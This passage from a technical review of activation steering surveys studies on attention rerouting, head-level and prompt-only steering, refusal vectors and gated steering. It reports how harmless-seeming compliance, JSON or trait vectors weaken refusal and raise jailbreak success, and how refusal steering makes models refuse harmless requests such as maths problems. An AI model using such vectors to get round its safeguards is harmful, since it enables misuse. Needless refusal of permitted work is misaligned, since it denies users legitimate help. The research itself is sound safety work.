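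The experiment makes the other methods look worse than they would in careful use. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise the steering score, without regard to accuracy, and then kept that strength for the accuracy tests. They also applied CAA at every layer, whereas developers normally apply it at one, so the score of 14.0 is weak evidence of how CAA performs in normal use.

The gap was smaller in a separate test that used only the power-seeking vector at a fixed strength. The model answered 53% of GSM8K questions correctly with plain query steering and 70% with SKOP, compared with 75% without steering. The two methods had nearly equal power-seeking scores, at 2.50 and 2.43, and SKOP reduced false claims of missing information from 11% of replies to 1%. All the GSM8K results come from the same 100 questions, so SKOP's remaining 5-point loss is a difference of five questions.

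SKOP also worked without the GSM8K examples normally used to prepare it, though they might explain some of its advantage. When it was prepared with instruction-following examples alone and the model was steered toward truthfulness, average accuracy across the four benchmarks was 52.4, compared with 55.5 with the usual mixture, 26.6 with plain query steering and 59.6 without steering.

Shortening the vector also does not fully explain why SKOP helps. When the researchers shortened the original vectors in the risky heads to the same length as SKOP's, truthfulness was about the same as with SKOP, but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP. When they left the risky heads unsteered, accuracy was 56.6 and truthfulness fell. Oddly, steering those heads with SKOP's vector preserved more accuracy than not steering them at all, which the rerouting account does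 not explain.

The researchers also steered only the risky heads, using one part of the vector at a time. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in accuracy. The part that SKOP removes produced little gain in truthfulness and most of the loss in accuracy. This is the best evidence that attention moving from focus to tail tokens causes much of the damage, at least in query steering.

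### Long prompts

Attention matters most when a long prompt contains a single relevant fact. Luo and colleagues hid a value in up to 16,000 tokens of distracting text and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to retrieve it. At the same time, they steered the model to put its whole reply in quotation marks.

| | Used quotation marks, 1,000 tokens | Used quotation marks, 16,000 tokens | Retrieved the value, 1,000 tokens | Retrieved the value, 16,000 tokens |
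|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| DISCO-Q | 88.5% | 36.4% | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Comm Steer | 89.6% | 65.8% | 98.3% | 55.7% |
| SKOP | 84.6% | 71.6% | 99.8% | 88.2% |

Steering that looks harmless on a short prompt can therefore fail on a long one, probably because a long prompt has more tail tokens, which leave the focus tokens a smaller share of attention to begin with. If steering lowers the log-odds of attention on the focus tokens by 2, a 99% share falls to 93%, but a 90% share falls to 55%. SKOP still lost almost 10 points, and this test covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

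### Whether the same explanation holds for the residual stream

Most steering acts on the residual stream, where a vector changes queries, keys, values and the input to the feed-forward network at once. Luo and colleagues cannot isolate rerouting there, so SKOP cannot be applied directly to residual-stream steering.

Residual-stream steering may work without redirecting attention between tokens. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B while holding all attention weights at their unsteered values, which reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%. The refusal vector mostly changed the information that attention heads passed on and hardly affected which tokens they took it from.

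If the same is true of other behaviours, a developer might be able to lose less accuracy by steering the residual stream while keeping attention fixed. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusal, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage to arithmetic this would prevent.

### Steering a few attention heads

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector taken from it may contain much that is unrelated to the intended behaviour. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspected that strong steering amplifies this unrelated material. They steered Qwen2.5-7B toward humour through the residual stream and asked it how to recycle household items. As they increased the steering strength, the model's advice turned into disconnected jokes and then into the word "like" repeated.

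One way to find where a persona arises is to compute a mean-difference vector for each attention head's output and take its dot product with the vector for the whole attention layer. A high value means that the head contributes strongly to the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in layer 14 ranked highest for all six personas tested, which ranged from evil to passionate. Qwen2.5-7B had three such heads in layer 20, although hallucination responded better to steering in layer 19.

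The researchers call these style modulation heads. When a prompt asked Qwen to adopt a persona, zeroing the outputs of these heads and of the top heads in two other layers sharply weakened the persona, while removing random heads did not.

They then compared steering these heads with steering at other sites, measuring how much of a persona each site could produce while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. For humour in Qwen, the average was 60.7 when they steered the selected heads, 29.6 when they steered the residual stream just after attention, and 17.8 when they steered it after the feed-forward network. The selected heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models and both adding and suppressing personas.

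Three of the four exceptions came from amplifying harmful traits in Llama, and the fourth was in Qwen. For hallucination in Llama, steering the residual stream after attention scored 56.3, while steering the heads scored only 38.5. Steering the heads also compared less favourably on standard benchmarks than on coherence. In the table, perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, so lower is better.

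| Measure | Suppressing a persona | Amplifying a persona |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Heads best | Residual-stream sites sometimes better |
| Perplexity | Heads best in most cases | Heads best in most cases |
| IFEval | Heads best | Residual-stream sites sometimes better |

Izawa and colleagues attribute the weaker results to harmful traits and suggest that such traits involve more of the network than style does. But in their figure captions, they describe the residual-stream sites as better on MMLU and IFEval for amplification in general. The disadvantage on MMLU may be small, because residual-stream steering lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores by at most half a point for every persona except hallucination. Their method is therefore most convincing for suppressing a persona, or for adding a harmless style when the coherence of the text matters most.

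Steering head outputs doesn't protect accuracy by itself. In Luo and colleagues' table, ITI steered the outputs of every head in every layer and scored only 20.6 on GSM8K. The benefit in Izawa and colleagues' study probably comes from steering so few heads.

Other work favours steering attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering the residual stream or feed-forward networks sometimes reduced sycophancy but often made the output worse, and that the effect did not increase steadily with steering strength. *LocUS* (2026) restricts steering further, to a few heads, and steers each one only along directions associated with words for the intended concept.

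Steering may be harder to confine in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in the Qwen model the most effective layer depended on the trait. A developer would have to repeat the search for each model and might need to steer more heads.

### Steering only the prompt

A vector that acts on every generated token can interfere with each step of a calculation. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, avoided this by steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. In Gemma's chat format, these tokens are markers that surround the user's message. The model stores the keys and values of prompt tokens and uses them to generate each new token, so steering just four of them can influence the whole reply.

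Ordinary steering vectors don't work well this way, so the researchers trained new ones. For each concept, they collected 72 neutral instructions and had GPT-4o-mini write replies that incorporated the concept. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector to make the steered model more likely to produce those replies. Another version also used neutral replies and trained the vector to make the model favour the replies with the concept over the neutral ones.

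They trained the strength α together with the direction v, so that nobody has to search for a suitable strength afterwards. The push on each steered token is αv, and one training step changes it by:

change in αv = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

If the learning rates for v and α are too large, training becomes unstable, and if they are badly matched, either v or α hardly learns. Based on a mathematical analysis of very wide models, the researchers made the two rates inversely proportional to each other as the width n grows. They started the entries of v at around 1/√n and α at a multiple of √n, so that the starting push has a moderate size in every dimension, whatever the width of the model. For example, if each token's vector has 2,500 entries, √n is 50, so the entries of v start at around 0.02 and α at a multiple of 50. The researchers still had to tune the exact values, but only once for each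 model and layer.

The next table compares prompt-only vectors with vectors that act on every token of the prompt and reply, all trained only on the replies with the concept. Accuracy comes from tinyGSM8K, a short version of GSM8K. The last three columns come from prompts that told the model to avoid the concept. Their score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the reply still expressed the concept with the reply's relevance and fluency.

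| | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B | Forbidden concept, 2B | Forbidden concept, 9B | Forbidden concept, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Every token, half strength | 33.6% | 75.2% | 82.0% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
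| Prompt only | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Prompt-only steering preserved far more arithmetic performance than steering every token at full strength. In the two larger models, however, steering every token at half strength preserved even more. When the prompt forbade the concept, the half-strength vectors had almost no effect, while the prompt-only vectors often overrode the instruction. This is a reason to use prompt-only vectors when steering must withstand a direct conflict, but Bao and colleagues did not report how well half-strength vectors work on ordinary prompts.

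Some of the preserved accuracy also reflects weaker steering. The arithmetic prompts included worked examples and were about 1,000 tokens long, which weakened the effect of steering only four tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept scored only 0.33 out of 2 in the replies, compared with 1.18 when the researchers steered every token. Qwen2.5-32B provides a fairer comparison because the concept scored 1.02 with both methods, while accuracy was 78.2% when they steered four tokens and 6.6% when they steered every token.

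In the paper's tests, steering with prompt-only vectors still lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a short version of MMLU from 74.0% to 55.4%. Some of the arithmetic errors may be less serious than they look. For example, when one vector steered Qwen toward programming, the model answered a question about a delivery bill with code that would have calculated the right total. The reply was marked wrong because it did not state the total.

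Bao and colleagues also looked at attention in Gemma 2 2B while it answered a question about making a cake. Steering every token drew attention toward the marker at the start of the text, and several heads almost stopped attending to the words of the question. Steering only the prompt changed attention much less. The shift resembles the rerouting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but in the residual stream. This is a single example with one concept.

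Steering only the prompt can still damage the output if the vector acts on every prompt token. When Bao and colleagues steered the whole prompt, the concept became more prominent than with any other choice of tokens, but the overall score, which also reflects relevance and fluency, was lower than with four tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also reports that the choice of tokens changes both the effective strength and the point at which output becomes unstable. In its Llama experiments, the largest multiplier was 80 for the last prompt token alone, 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for all tokens in the prompt and reply. A multiplier that is safe at one token could therefore be far too strong across a whole prompt.

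Steering can also stop soon after it begins. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only briefly at the start, often at a single token, kept much of the behaviour and preserved general abilities better than continuous steering. This brief steering may change a lasting internal state, or it may change the first words of the reply, which then influence the rest. In the second case, switching off the vector would not by itself return the model to the task, because the model would still be reading those words.

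## Safety steering and ordinary requests

Restricting where a vector acts can protect abilities unrelated to the steering objective, but it can't resolve a conflict over whether the model should answer at all. Safety steering causes such conflicts. A vector that strengthens refusal makes a model turn down harmless requests. A vector for something harmless, such as tidier formatting, can also weaken refusal so that the model answers dangerous requests.

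### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. Cheng and colleagues followed their recipe in the study of refusal and attention. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activation at a token just after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

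r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Adding r at every token makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The over-refusal follows almost directly from the definition. At the layer and token where the researchers measured r, adding it once to harmless requests gives:

mean(h for harmless requests) + r = mean(h for harmful requests)

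On average, the activations for harmless requests then end up where those for harmful ones normally are, and the later layers respond as they would to a harmful request. A weaker push moves them only part of the way, but a request that already resembles a dangerous one should need a smaller push before the model refuses it. The XSTest benchmark collects harmless requests like this, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

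### Accuracy lost on safe questions

O'Brien and colleagues held Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature at 10 or at 12, and their fuller results allow a comparison of over-refusal with lost accuracy.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
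| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the value from 10 to 12 did more harm than good. The refusal rate rose by 5 percentage points on the unsafe prompts, but it also rose by 28 points on WildGuard's safe prompts, and scores fell by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

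The safety system prompt is further evidence that over-refusal doesn't explain the lost arithmetic accuracy. The system prompt caused more refusals of XSTest's safe prompts than steering the feature did at either setting, yet accuracy hardly changed. Any method that makes a model more cautious may make it refuse some harmless requests, but arithmetic accuracy fell with steering.

Accuracy fell in all the broad MMLU categories, including mathematics, not just in subjects that might sound dangerous. The steered model also chose option C much more often than any other letter, so part of the loss may come from a bias toward one letter, similar to that of the function vectors that favoured the same label regardless of its meaning.

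To test whether refusal caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The comparison suggests that the drop comes from forcing a single feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. The control is imperfect because the researchers had found both features in the same refusal.

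Their autoencoder was also fairly small, with 24,576 features, and a larger one might isolate refusal more cleanly. But the pattern seen in Phi-3 Mini also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where holding a refusal feature at 2.5 raised the refusal rate from 59.8% to 80.0% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on safe ones. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

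### Harmless objectives that weaken refusal

Steering that doesn't target refusal can still change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues audited nine CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and short-sightedness. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-7B-it and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe reply, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

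Steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. Most of the change appeared when the user was already trying to bypass the model's refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average change, up or down, was 3.3 points for plain harmful requests, but 20.6 and 15.6 points for two simple jailbreak templates.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect safety. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But steering toward coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks succeed less often.

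Li and colleagues explain these results by geometry. If the refusal direction has length 1, steering moves each activation along it by:

push along the refusal direction = α × |v| × cos(v, r)

A vector pushes toward refusal if its cosine is positive and against it if the cosine is negative. For one jailbreak template, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It accounted for almost none in Qwen2.5-3B, although that model showed the pattern with plain requests and the other template.

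Attack success also changed more steeply with the cosine in larger Qwen models, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity. Longer vectors in those models could also explain the steeper slope, since the cosine does not depend on the vector's length, |v|.

**False refusals.** The alignment between steering vectors and the refusal direction also affected ordinary requests. In the Qwen models, false refusals rose sharply under the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which is aligned with refusal, and fell under a self-awareness vector, which points in the opposite direction. Steering that isn't meant to affect safety can therefore cause over-refusal, and a vector that reduces false refusals may also make the model easier to misuse.

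Steering mostly had little effect on MMLU and TriviaQA scores, and the largest change was a gain on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B. But these results are limited evidence that steering preserves performance. In all four Qwen models, TriviaQA accuracy was identical to the first decimal place at every setting, so steering probably altered few answers. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU at every setting, below the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have shown a loss.

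**Removing the refusal component.** If the overlap causes the harm, a developer could subtract it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Removing a steering vector's refusal component should preserve most of the intended behaviour. For example, a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.2 has a refusal component of −2. Removing that component leaves a vector of length √(100 − 4), or about 9.8.

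Subtracting the component reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. This suggests that the component causes some of the harm, but that most of the harm has another cause. The cosine is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for identifying what to remove from them.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may involve several directions, so a vector can be at right angles to one and still oppose another. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector into a push against refusal. Cheng and colleagues provide some support for the first explanation. They made refusal vectors in three ways for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors worked through largely the same connections in the network, even though their cosine similarities with one another were only 0.10 to 0.42, so removing one direction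 could leave much of another intact.

### Steering for compliance and for formatting

The audit used traits that researchers study, but a company would want few of them in a product. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might deploy. One was meant to reduce needless refusals, and the other to make the model reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They made both from harmless examples and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

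Both vectors achieved their purpose:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |

The researchers then sent each model 400 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 38.5%, but it had reduced needless refusals by only 2 points because there were so few to remove. In Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the share of harmful replies from 0% to 11.5%.

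Steering also made automated jailbreaks more effective. The strongest jailbreak succeeded 77% of the time on unsteered Llama 2 7B, 95% with the compliance vector, and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two weaker jailbreaks also succeeded more often with steering, but the tests used only 50 requests each, so the smallest gain, from 10% to 14%, represents two requests.

Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector by finding a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies and reversing it, so a loss of safety is to be expected. The loss of safety from the JSON vector is more troubling because formatting has no evident connection with harm. The researchers also limited the steering toward JSON by adjusting its strength at each token so that the activation reached only the average level for prompts that requested JSON.

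Their explanation concerns the first words of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest of the reply, given the opening)

Once a reply opens with an apology, the model nearly always goes on to refuse. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 80% of the remaining cases. It then gives harmful replies 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8). If steering lowers refusal openings to 70%, that rate rises to 24%, even though the 80% figure hasn't changed. A JSON reply usually starts with a brace, so the format itself may keep the model from opening with an apology.

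Consistent with this account, steering changed the models' output probabilities most in the first few tokens. Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful prompts more like harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region. This evidence is weaker because such maps distort distances and the researchers drew the boundary on the map, not in the full activation space.

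A conference abstract for *Steering Externalities* reports similar losses of safety when steering for truthfulness or better reasoning. In a preliminary test, the researchers reduced the loss while preserving usefulness by including harmful prompts among the examples for the compliance vector. They also recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a benchmark designed to detect unintended changes in behaviours other than the one being steered.

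### Whether the safety cost is separable

The strongest reply to the audit comes from two of its own contributors. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the part of a vector that weakens safety contributes little to the intended behaviour, so a developer can remove one and keep the other. Subtracting the standard refusal direction falls short, in their view, because it isn't necessarily the direction through which a given vector does its harm. They therefore learn a new direction, d, for each vector and subtract it in the same way:

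v* = v − (v · d)d

The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only d. It tries to restore refusal of harmful requests under two constraints, which makes this a constrained optimisation:

minimise the safety loss, subject to effect loss ≤ εₑ and false-refusal loss ≤ ε_f

The safety loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests. It counts only tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot", and only within the first four tokens of the reply. If the unsteered model gives such a token probability p and the steered model gives it q, the token adds p × log(p/q) to the loss. With p = 0.8, this is 0.55 when q = 0.4 and −0.09 when q = 0.9, so training also rewards a model for refusing more readily than it did before steering.

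**The effect loss** measures how much the model's output with the corrected vector differs from its output with the original vector, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. It compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at 16 positions in each reply.

**The false-refusal loss** applies the refusal-token measure to harmless requests. Li and Kasneci set its limit to zero, so the corrected vector should not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests than it is without steering.

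Each constraint has a weight, λ, in the total that training minimises:

total = safety loss + λₑ(effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f(false-refusal loss − ε_f)

After each step, each constraint's weight rises if the constraint is violated and falls, though never below zero, if it holds. Training therefore focuses on safety as long as the behaviour persists and the model still answers harmless requests. In these experiments, the procedure came close to satisfying both constraints, though it doesn't guarantee the best possible direction.

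Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which they chose because models respond to them most reliably. The table shows attack success at a multiplier of 1, averaged over the three behaviours and seven test conditions, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
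| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard direction left the worst case almost unchanged in two of the three models, but removing the learned direction restored safety to roughly the unsteered level or better. The recovery held for three kinds of jailbreak excluded from training. At multipliers up to 1.5 in either direction, the average for the three behaviours was never more than 5 points above the unsteered rate.

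The corrected vectors mostly preserved the intended behaviour, retaining on average 105% of the original steering effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. For positive steering in Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was around 75%. Li and Kasneci suggest that safety-degrading and useful components partly compete, which would explain the values above 100%. The general form of their method also rescales the corrected vector to its original length, which could by itself strengthen the behaviour if they did so here.

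The corrected vectors also kept false refusals low, raising them over the unsteered model by at most 1.5 points on ordinary instructions and at most 3.2 points on XSTest. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the original corrigibility vector had reduced false refusals on XSTest by 5.6 points, while the corrected one reduced them by only 1.8. Some of the original vector's reduction evidently came from the same weakening of refusal that helped attackers.

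Given these results, it is fair to call the safe and useful parts of a vector separable, but they lie so close together that a developer has to measure both while separating them. For the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B, training without the false-refusal constraint raised false refusals by 13 points. Training without either constraint raised them by 50 points, and the intended behaviour fell well below its unsteered level because the model refused most requests. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success a little further but cut the steering effect by more than half.

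The argument also doesn't apply to every objective. A compliance vector like Xiong and colleagues' is meant to weaken refusal, so removing the part that does this would remove the steering objective too. A vector toward refusal has the same problem, because the refusal it promotes is itself what conflicts with harmless requests. In these cases, a developer needs a way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as conditional refusal methods attempt to do.

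### Steering against social bias

Side effects on social bias can be harder to recognise than failures involving refusal, because an average can hide them. They have concerned researchers since early experiments with sparse autoencoder features. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers amplified or suppressed 29 features related to bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range.

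Even inside the range, features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender-bias score on BBQ by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's choices on immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers had picked features by the text that activated them, which doesn't determine their effects when set to a high value.

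Steering with two more promising features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories with at most a slight loss of accuracy on the benchmark. In a preliminary comparison, prompts affected political answers about as precisely as steering did, so unintended effects may not be unique to steering.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared the effects of steering against stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. Aggregate bias scores concealed this difference.

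Suppose, for example, that a model chooses a stereotyped answer 50% of the time, an answer that contradicts the stereotype 30% of the time, and an unrelated answer 20% of the time. If the score ignores unrelated answers, the stereotyped share is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If steering then cuts unrelated answers to 5% and raises contradicting answers to 45%, the stereotyped share falls to 50 out of 95, or 52.6%. The score improves by almost 10 points even though the model chooses stereotyped answers as often as before.

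Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more and a vector can't affect one without the others. If they are right, the problem would be worst in the chat assistants people use, since nearly all of them are fine-tuned. A vector that works without side effects in a pretrained model could then fail in the assistant built from it.

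*Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, reports a more favourable result with eight steering vectors for biases such as age, gender and race. The vectors were tuned on the BBQ benchmark and improved results there by an average of 12.8%, but by only 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet. They also did better than prompting. These averages don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer stereotypes and how much from changes in other answers.

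## Gates that apply steering only when it is needed

A developer can limit over-refusal by adding the refusal vector only when a request is harmful. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write this kind of steering as:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

The gate, g(h), is a number that depends on the activation. When it is 0, the model runs unsteered, and when it is 1, the full steering term αv is added to the activation. Plain steering sets g(h) to 1 for every input. Some designs compute the gate once per prompt, others compute it at every token, and the most fine-grained compute it separately for each entry of the activation.

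### Checking the prompt once

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two vectors. One is the refusal vector v. The other is a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger refusal. The gate is a switch:

g(h) = 1 if |h · c| / (|h| |c|) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The fraction is the cosine similarity between h and c without its sign, and θ is a threshold. (Lee and colleagues write it as the similarity between h and its projection onto c, and in practice they also pass the projection through the tanh function.)

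To make c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold, because in some layers harmful prompts are less similar to c than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate uses layer 7 and opens when the similarity is below 0.048.

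*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the official code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the refusal vector acts on the whole reply. Otherwise, the whole reply is unsteered, even if it turns harmful halfway through.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it:

| | Harmful prompts refused, unsteered | Harmful prompts refused, CAST | Harmless prompts refused, unsteered | Harmless prompts refused, CAST |
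|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison restricts a model to one subject, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This restriction worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest; hate speech, for example, was easier to separate from other prompts than legal opinions were.

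The toy model with two numbers per token shows how the gate can fail. The first number tracks refusal and the second tracks progress on the task, so c is (1, 0). A harmless arithmetic question at (0, 4) has a similarity of 0 with c. A disguised request for something dangerous, at (2, 4), has a similarity of 0.45, and a harmless question about killing a Python process, at (2, 3), has 0.55. Any threshold low enough to trigger steering on the dangerous request therefore also triggers it on the Python question. Real activations have thousands of entries, which leaves more room to tell such prompts apart, but the gate uses only one direction.

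### When few requests need steering

Most requests to an ordinary assistant are harmless, so even a gate with a false alarm rate of about 2% can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 1% of requests need steering, and that the gate opens on 95% of these and on 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, the gate opens on 95 of the 100 that need steering and on 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The model is therefore steered on 293 requests, 68% of which are harmless.

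The share depends strongly on how common harmful requests are:

| Requests that need steering | Share of steered requests that are harmless |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% |

Lee and colleagues used a test set with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which corresponds to the last row. Such a test set is a poor guide to what a developer would find in a log of steered conversations.

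Most users would still hardly notice this gate, since it leaves 98% of harmless requests alone. If steering lowers accuracy by 20 points when it is on, the average loss over all harmless requests is only 0.4 points. But the false alarms may be concentrated in one kind of task. If maths problems make up 2% of harmless requests, and the gate opens on all of them and on no other harmless requests, the false alarm rate is still 2%, but accuracy on maths falls by the full 20 points.

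Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on three models in *AlphaSteer*. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 79% to 0% in Gemma-2-9b-IT. All three models also scored 0% on MATH, a set of harder problems. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate classifying maths problems as malicious.

### A push that vanishes on harmless prompts

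AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose instead, has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + αΔh

The steering term Δh should be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose the columns of a matrix H are the last-token activations of many harmless prompts. The requirement for harmless prompts is then ΔH = 0, which means that every row of Δ must be at right angles to every one of these activations. The vectors with this property form the left null space of H.

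With many prompts H is very wide, so the researchers work with the smaller square matrix HHᵀ. If x is an eigenvector of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero, then:

0 = xᵀHHᵀx = |Hᵀx|²

If Hᵀx has length zero, x is at right angles to all the harmless activations. The matrix U has these eigenvectors, each of length 1, as its columns. The projection P = UUᵀ maps every harmless activation to zero, so PH = 0. Therefore, Δ = MP satisfies the requirement for any matrix M.

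That leaves M free for the harmful prompts. The researchers choose it by regression, so that MPh comes as close as possible to r for each harmful activation h, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting. Because the target is the same vector r every time, the solution reduces to the general gate equation with v = r:

g(h) = w · Ph

Here w is a vector fitted so that g(h) is close to 1 on harmful prompts. So the gate is a linear score computed on the part of the activation that harmless prompts don't use.

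In the toy model, suppose the harmless calibration prompts are at (0, 4) and (0, 2). Their first number is always zero, so P keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. The dangerous request at (2, 4) becomes (2, 0), and without the penalty, w = (0.5, 0) gives it a gate value of 1. With r = (3, −1) and α = 1, the request moves to (5, 3) and the model refuses. The sum at (0, 4) does not move. But the Python question at (2, 3) also gets a gate value of 1 and moves to (5, 2), because the calibration prompts included nothing like it. Adding it to them would not help here, since the harmless prompts would then span both dimensions and leave no null space.

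Real activations from harmless prompts also vary at least slightly in almost every direction. The researchers therefore treat a fixed percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so the method still steers harmless prompts slightly.

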